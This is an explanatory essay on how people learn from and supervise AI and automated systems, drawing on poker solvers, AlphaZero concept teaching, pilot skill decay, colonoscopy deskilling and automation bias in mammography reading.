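The difference between an answer and its reason is easier to see in poker, because the reason is a short calculation. Players can't see each other's cards, so someone who bets only with strong hands reveals their strength by betting. Good players therefore also bluff, by betting with weak hands in the hope that the opponent folds. A solver, a program that computes a strategy that is very hard to beat, calculates how often they should bluff.

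The user gives the solver the shared cards, the money in the pot, the allowed bet sizes and the hands each player might hold. The solver looks for a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain much by changing only their own. It measures the remaining gain as exploitability, the extra amount an opponent who knew the strategy completely could win against it on average.

Many solvers get there by playing against themselves, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation:

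1. Start with any strategy, such as choosing every action equally often.
2. Play the situation through against a copy, with the various hands that both sides might hold.
3. At each decision, calculate how much more each action would have won than the current mix of actions did. This difference is the action's regret.
4. Add it to a running total for that action.
5. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. If betting has a total of 30 chips and checking (not betting) has 10, bet three times out of four.
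6. Repeat many thousands of times, then take the average of the strategies from all the rounds.

If one copy bluffs too much, the other builds up regret for not calling (matching the bet to see the cards), so it calls more often. Bluffs then lose money, and the first copy's total for bluffing falls. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages settle down.

In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the exploitability of the average strategies is at most the sum of the two players' average regret per round. After *T* rounds, the upper limit on that regret is proportional to 1/√*T*, so playing four times as many rounds halves that limit. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players. Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon program that used a form of the method, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em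 in 2017.

The solver gives its user a table showing how often to take each action with each hand and how much that action should earn. A player can learn these frequencies without knowing which assumptions about the opponent produced them.

### A bluff that stops working

Suppose two players have reached the river, the last round of betting, and the pot contains 1 unit. The first player has either a winning hand or nothing. The second has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. The first player bets 1, the size of the pot.

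The second player risks 1 by calling and can win 2, the pot plus the bet. If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, a call wins 2 against a bluff and loses 1 otherwise, so on average it earns 2*b* − (1 − *b*), or 3*b* − 1. That is zero when *b* is one third, which makes calling and folding equally good. With fewer bluffs the second player should always fold, and with more they should always call.

A bluff wins the pot of 1 if the second player folds and loses 1 if they call. If they call with frequency *c*, a bluff earns (1 − *c*) − *c*, or 1 − 2*c*, on average, which is zero when *c* is one half. So in the solver's solution, one third of the bets are bluffs and the second player calls half the time.

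Now suppose the opponent calls 70% of the time. Each bluff then loses 0.4 of the pot on average (1 − 1.4 = −0.4), while giving up the weak hand without betting loses nothing more, so the first player should stop bluffing.

A player who has memorised "one third bluffs" may never notice, because their winning hands now earn more. A bet with a winning hand takes the pot and gains the equivalent of another pot whenever the opponent calls, so it earns 1 + *c* pots on average. The following figures are also in pots.

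| | Opponent calls 50% | Opponent calls 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Each bet with a winning hand | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Each bluff | 0 | −0.40 |
| Average per hand, with one third bluffs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average per hand, giving up the weak hands | 1.00 | 1.13 |

The loss on bluffs exactly cancels the extra gain on winning hands, so the memoriser earns 1.00 per hand against both opponents and their overall results don't reveal the problem. A player who knows that the solver's bluffs break even only if the opponent folds half the time will watch how often the opponent folds. If the opponent calls too often, that player stops bluffing with weak hands and earns 0.13 more per hand.

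The same reasoning covers cases that the memoriser would have to learn separately. Against an opponent who calls only 30% of the time, each bluff earns 0.4 and the player should bluff more. If the bet is *s* times the pot, bluffs should make up *s*/(1 + 2*s*) of the player's bets, and the opponent should call 1/(1 + *s*) of the time. For a bet of half the pot, one quarter of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call two thirds of the time.

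Memorising the solver's frequencies is still sensible when a player knows little about the opponent. The memoriser averages 1.00 in this situation however often the opponent calls. If a player stops bluffing, an opponent who notices can fold every time and cut that average to 0.67. Copying a solver can make someone a much better poker player without teaching them when to depart from its frequencies.

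Knowing the reason matters even more when reviewing another person's play. A reviewer who compares each decision with the solver's table will approve the losing bluff. The table may also not fit the situation under review, because the solver worked from hands and bet sizes that somebody typed in. A reviewer has to know which assumptions the solver's answer depends on to catch that error. The arithmetic shows how such mistakes can stay hidden, but it does not measure how often real players make them.

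### Chess hints with and without reasons

An obvious remedy is for the program to give its reasons as well. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tried this with 60 people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts. They played simplified endgames, with at most 12 pieces on the board, on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with the help assigned to their group, and three more without help. The groups received:

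- no help;
- the best move, highlighted on the board;
- the highlighted move with a reason drawn from the engine's scoring formula;
- the highlighted move with that kind of reason or a more basic one, such as that the move captures a piece or leads to checkmate.

The reasons came from the engine Stockfish, whose formula added up more than 100 factors, such as danger to the king and the number of legal moves. The researchers' program picked the factors that counted most for a move and turned them into a sentence. It could also warn a player about a poor move.

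In the games without help, people who had seen only highlighted moves did not do significantly better than people who had received no help. Every board was new, so remembering a highlighted move did not help by itself. People given reasons based only on the scoring formula did not do significantly better either. The group given fuller reasons won significantly more often than both the unhelped group and the group that saw only highlighted moves. Their moves were also significantly better on average than the unhelped group's, but not significantly better than those of the highlighted-moves group.

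This modestly supports giving reasons. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from hints. The two groups that received reasons also didn't differ significantly in their play, so Das and Chernova can't show that the basic reasons made the difference. If they did, participants may have learned something as simple as "look for checkmate", which helps a lot in positions that a good player can win in fewer than five moves.

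### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People could read Stockfish's reasons because programmers had named the factors in its formula. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its knowledge is spread over the internal numbers of a neural network, with no named factors. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched those numbers for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

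AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. In each position the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and recorded the activity of one layer of the network at every step. They then looked for a direction in that activity, a vector *v*, that separated the good line from the bad ones. In mathematical terms, they minimised ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries in *v*, on the condition that

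*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activity on the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ the activity on a rejected one. Minimising the sum pushes most entries to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers call the resulting vector a concept.

Most of these vectors were useless or already familiar to people, so the team filtered them:

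- To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.
- To find teachable ones, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- To find new ones, they checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

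The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut and colleagues thank by name in the preprint. They first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts each, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its calculated lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and published the scores without saying whose they were.

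| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

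The experiment also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines. The grandmasters may have improved simply because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. They call the result a proof of concept.

The grandmasters saw examples and had to find the common idea. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, so this is also not quite a case of a program giving its reasons.

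A single example may not show why a move works. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, and stands better because of that weakness. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn move, so a player who copied it but skipped the bishop's detour would lose the game.

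*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) adds that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. They had learned enough to think of the move but not enough to judge it best. One of them rejected a pawn advance because Black could answer it with a rook move, but in AlphaZero's evaluation that answer left the rook badly placed. If even grandmasters sometimes reject a superhuman move after considering it, a less expert supervisor will probably reject good AI decisions as well as accept bad ones.

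### Playing better and judging better

In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), Vazquez Nuñez argues that people who rely on AI don't find out what they have failed to understand. Vazquez Nuñez began teaching at an online Go school in 2020 and estimates that about half of the students used AI in at least one practice game, although no prizes or ratings were at stake. Students who admitted it said they had stayed in control and were still learning. Players who suspect someone else of cheating usually check the game with their own engine. Once they have seen the engine's choice, the suspicious move looks natural to them, and they underestimate the chance that the player cheated.

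This is one teacher's testimony, and cheating during a game removes practice in a way that studying the game afterwards does not. Das and Chernova's experiment found no clear sign of an illusion of learning, since players who had seen only highlighted moves did not rate their own progress significantly higher than players who had received no help did. But the poker example shows that such an illusion could easily last, because the memoriser's winnings stay the same when the strategy stops fitting the opponent.

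Copying improves people's performance where the remembered answers apply, as in Go openings and against unknown poker opponents. It also gives them a limited ability to evaluate play, since someone who remembers the program's choice can see when another player departs from it. That is often enough to correct a student. Copying doesn't help people find the program's own errors, because they would be checking its choice against their memory of that same choice.

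It is uncertain how far the professionals' evaluating skill goes beyond this, because Choi, Das, Schut and their co-authors all measured which moves players chose and did not ask them to find faults in the program's play. Commenters on Vazquez Nuñez's post discuss one known fault in KataGo, which has rated large ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when the opponent could capture them. A human player has beaten a program by exploiting this, and later training has only partly fixed the problem. Someone who had learned from KataGo to call such a group safe would repeat the error, but a club player could see the danger by counting the empty points around the ring.

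## How unused skills decay in pilots, accountants and endoscopists

Airline pilots, accountants and some doctors use automated systems while they work, unlike tournament players of chess and Go, so they can get out of practice at the tasks those systems do for them. When they have to work without the systems, they have usually kept some skills better than others.

### Which skills fade first

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, lasted surprisingly well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but mental skills got significantly worse. These included recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping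 track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising that something was wrong.

A likely reason for the difference is that the instruments help with hand control. A pilot who drifts off a heading sees the needle move and corrects it, even if a bit clumsily. Nothing in the cockpit reminds pilots of a step they have forgotten, unless they think to look at the chart. Pilots also repeat the same control movements thousands of times, until they no longer have to think about them, but they may work through a particular instrument failure only a few times in a career.

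Using automation differs from taking a four-month break because pilots still spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit. They can stay in practice by occasionally switching it off or by checking its work during the flight. Casner and colleagues reasoned that pilots who followed along should keep their mental skills, while those who set the automation and stopped monitoring it should lose them.

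### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

To test this, Casner and colleagues recruited 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for American airlines and had an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, where the researchers took away different aids:

- the autopilot, which moves the controls;
- the flight director, which shows the pilot which way to move them;
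- the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a planned route;
- the system that warns the crew about faulty instruments.

All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two said they still practised it. Even so, their hand flying held up fairly well. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, which could easily be chance. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, and in the other in only 2 of 32. (The paper's table gives the higher figure for flying without the flight director, while its text gives it for flying with it.)

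Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to find their way by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots had remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

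The researchers also introduced three instrument faults without any automatic warning. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
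| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem, but many failed to check the other instruments, find the cause and act before the fault had consequences. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. This is discouraging for supervision, because a person who can tell that a machine has gone wrong but not how may be unable to fix it.

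The experiment can't show how much of this trouble came from disuse, because Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who navigated by beacon every week, and nobody had tested these 16 before they began using automation. The instrument faults might have troubled any pilot. Those who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines train for a few familiar failures. The case for disuse is stronger for navigation, which the pilots had once done competently but had since stopped practising altogether.

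### Minds that wander while the machine flies

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with about 7% when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand flying.

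Casner and colleagues think that some pilots stopped following the flight while the computer handled it, and so lost the practice that following it provides. That would explain how someone can spend 600 hours a year in a cockpit and still lose the ability to navigate. But distractible people may just make more mistakes during the test, whatever their habits at work. The study also had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation with navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

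If the researchers' explanation is right, people who monitor a machine keep their skill only by doing the mental work alongside it. This would refine Bainbridge's warning that operators turn back into novices after long periods of monitoring, since some operators would decline much faster than others.

### Studies that found weaker hand flying

Other researchers have found clear differences in hand flying. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to fly an instrument approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then break off the landing. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak.

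Total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure of performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours. That accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. It may overstate the effect of practice, because pilots have some choice about when to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do so more often.

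Pilots have limited choice about how many landings their schedules give them. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used differences in schedules to compare 126 randomly selected pilots at a European airline, where short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month and long-haul pilots made two or three. In a simulated approach flown by hand, the long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or years since flight school.

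In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for keeping a licence, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' average error was more than twice as large. Some of these pilots were probably also among the 126, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

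The two groups flew different aircraft, which weakens the comparison. The long-haul pilots' Airbus A340 is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul pilots' A320. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge this in *Stirring the Pot*, but point out that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. A smaller American study did not find the same pattern. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and those who flew large long-haul aircraft did no worse than those who made many more landings. Both groups' average grades were below the American standard for an airline pilot's licence.

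These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 10 knots or 300 feet. A pilot whose typical speed error had grown from 3 knots to 7 would have passed their test but done noticeably worse in the European ones, which measured every departure from the ideal path. Ebbatson's task was also harder. Holding a steady speed with one engine out is partly mental work, because the pilot has to anticipate what the aircraft will do next. Most likely, hand control gets rougher with disuse but remains largely usable, whereas mental tracking fails in ways that can put an aircraft in the wrong place.

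### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues' *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined pilots' mental skills more closely. It compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Time away seemed to affect gathering information, putting it together and estimating more than planning, predicting or communicating. Pilots also forgot how the flight management and autopilot systems work together, but remembered local facts such as the terrain around Phoenix.

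So people can also lose the skill of operating automation if they stop using it. But time away doesn't explain every weakness. Twelve of the 24 had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern (a loop that an aircraft flies while it waits), and the pilots who were still flying had as much trouble as the others. Each group had eight people, which is enough to suggest which skills are fragile but too few to measure how fast they fade.

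Data from real flights are scarcer. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) mentions an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots pushed the rudder pedals back and forth too strongly after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. This doesn't show a decline, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The same article reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. If so, monitoring meant to catch poor flying also reduces the practice pilots need to improve.

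Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, offers a formula for the rate of decay:

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) · *e*^(−*λt*),

where *R*(*t*) is the level of skill after a time *t* without practice and *λ* sets how fast it fades. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding a 30% loss of mental skill in four months. That would make *λ* about 0.09 a month, and skill would fall to 80% of its starting level in two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues report no such loss and did not test anyone after a four-month break, so this calculation has no sound basis. Nobody in these studies tested the same pilots often enough to draw a curve.

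### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its account in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had just left the cockpit to two co-pilots, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections.

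The co-pilots had gone from watching a stable aircraft to flying it by hand, at high altitude and without reliable airspeeds. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never realized it had stalled. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the descent into the sea took no more than four and a half minutes.

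The aircraft could still fly, and the probes were blocked only temporarily. The crew needed to recognise what had happened, recall the procedure for unreliable airspeed and hold a steady attitude while they followed it. Recognising a fault and recalling a procedure are the kinds of mental skill that fade first. Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar fault five years later, and 15 of 16 set off the stall warning, even though they knew they were being tested. Most went on to find the cause.

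One accident can't prove that disuse was to blame. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained to hand-fly at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds. They may therefore have lacked the skill from the start, which would make the accident closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Fright and confusing warnings also played a part. But the accident clearly shows that when the autopilot disconnects, a supervisor can have too little time to relearn even a skill that would take only an afternoon.

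### Why people may not notice the loss

People usually discover that they have lost a skill when they try to use it, and a reliable machine gives them few occasions to try. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots said that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse, but pilots are less good at judging how much worse. All 30 of Gillen's pilots agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a set of difficult manoeuvres without automation. When they were graded shortly afterwards, their average grades fell below the licence standard. Lubold and colleagues also noticed gaps between what pilots thought they had done in the simulator and what they had actually done.

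Office workers may get even less warning than pilots that their skills have faded, because few of them take simulator tests. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that had relied on software for its fixed-asset accounting, the record of what long-lived property such as machinery cost and how much value it loses each year. The loss of skill came to light when the company stopped using the software and its accountants had to do the work themselves. Until then, the software had kept producing the figures, so neither the accountants nor their managers had much reason to ask who could still produce them without it.

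This case study covers one company and didn't test the accountants' skill before the software arrived. We therefore can't tell how much they had forgotten, or separate those who had forgotten from any who joined later and never learned. But the study extends the problem beyond cockpits to desk work, where nobody has to react within seconds. The accountants had time to relearn their task, but in the meantime they would have been poor judges of the software's output, and they had no warning of this.

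### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors are commonly judged by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

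Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, while doctors got used to it.

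The comparison of unaided colonoscopies covers 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The rate fell at all four centres.

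AI seems to have raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by 2.9 percentage points, compared with unaided examinations in the same months. But even with AI, the centres found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. Earlier trials mostly compared AI with unaided examinations by doctors who were also using AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI had made those doctors worse without it, the trials exaggerated its benefit.

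### What else could explain the fall

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have lowered the rate. One such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Their examinations rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

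The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Their median age was 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become much more common with age. A larger share were men, who have more adenomas, which partly offsets the age difference. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust well for the reason for the examination, which was unknown in 37% of cases. The doctors may also have worked faster to get through the extra patients. The usual check is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, but the study has no data on that.

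The detection rate with AI gives some support to the idea that the patients had changed. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, AI should have lifted the rate from 28.4% to around 34%. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, so that 22.4% was now the normal unaided rate, AI should have lifted it to about 27%, which is much closer to the 25.3% observed. Deskilling could produce the same figures, but only if doctors had also become worse at searching with the AI on, which is possible because the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view.

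Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These figures are mildly reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a substantial drop.

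Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This helps explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it doesn't explain as well why they fell at all four.

Outside experts raised similar doubts when the study appeared. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In their reply to letters in December 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori did not claim that it was. They were much more cautious than most headlines about the study, calling their work hypothesis-generating and saying that the field needed clinical studies to determine whether the effect was genuine.

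### A longer study from Japan

In the closest thing to a second test, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports, however, that detection without AI did not get worse after the centre introduced it. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved both with and without AI. Those who started lower neither improved significantly nor declined.

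If this is right, AI can teach a doctor who already searches well, much as engines taught chess players. Three years is also a better test of lasting decline than three months. But some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI, and they studied only one centre. (The editorial also contrasts their results with a fall in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although the Polish study included only experienced ones.)

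A letter from February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the patients examined without AI may instead have been sicker to begin with, despite the matching, since it is hard to believe that doctors using AI overlooked half of all cancers. If so, the sicker patients could also have kept the unaided detection rate high and hidden a decline in skill. The Japanese study therefore weakens the case that AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy, but does not settle the question.

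### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the Polish doctors did become worse at unaided examinations, it would be surprising if they had lost in three months a skill they had built up over almost 28 years. They were also still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, which makes such a loss more surprising. Pilots in the 1971 experiment kept well-practised hand-eye skills through four months without flying. Spotting a growth on a screen differs from steering, but it is closer to scanning instruments than to recalling a procedure.

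A drop in effort could happen much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he attributed it partly to over-reliance. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes less while AI was helping them, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also do so when the AI is off.

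Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more charitable explanation in a letter, "skill reallocation". When AI reliably points out growths, doctors may pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. Nothing in the Polish data supports this, because no measure of quality clearly improved. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure most of the things that doctors might have been doing better.

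Doctors working without AI may miss adenomas because they have lost skill or because they are paying less attention. The harm to the patient is the same, but the difference matters to the doctors' employer, since lost skill takes retraining and lost attention may not. A trial could separate the two causes by warning some doctors, at the start of each day without AI, that detection tends to drop on such days. If their detection rate recovered by the afternoon, they had not lost the skill.

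## Why reviewers miss errors while the AI is working: radiology

A supervisor can miss an AI's mistakes without having lost any skill. Radiology provides clearer evidence of this than colonoscopy because researchers can give the same doctor the same scan with and without an AI's output. If the doctor finds a cancer without the AI but misses it with the AI six weeks later, lost skill is unlikely to be the reason.

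### Wrong suggestions from a pretend AI

Automation bias leads people either to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second mistake is harder to catch because there is no recommendation on the screen to question.

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

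| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine, and still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience did help, especially when the AI's suggestion overstated the risk of cancer. Inexperienced readers were much more likely to follow those suggestions. But the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions couldn't tell which of them would catch incorrect ones.

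These figures probably overstate the harm. Every reader saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure how well they read without one, and the correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. The scoring also counted a neighbouring category as wrong, even if the patient would have received much the same care.

### The same readers six weeks later

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas and scores them. The researchers deliberately included many cases that Lunit had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose scans it had wrongly marked.

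On the 14 missed cancers, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading, though a second reading should, if anything, improve detection. The sample of ten readers is also small. Still, the drop is large, and experienced readers don't lose their skill at reading mammograms in six weeks.

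Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the readers' misses to this drop, writing that their visual search contracted. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. If so, telling readers to search more thoroughly would not help much.

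In an earlier eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI, RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports. They also spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the AI has flagged the right place, but it can make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer somewhere else.

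Surprisingly, readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues did better with the AI even on healthy women it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI. Only two did so with it, although it displayed three prompts. The highest of its scores was 35 out of 100, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

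The researchers conclude that companies should tune their products to miss fewer cancers, since people can dismiss false prompts. They also want companies to avoid adding prompts, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none. Doing both would require a better AI.

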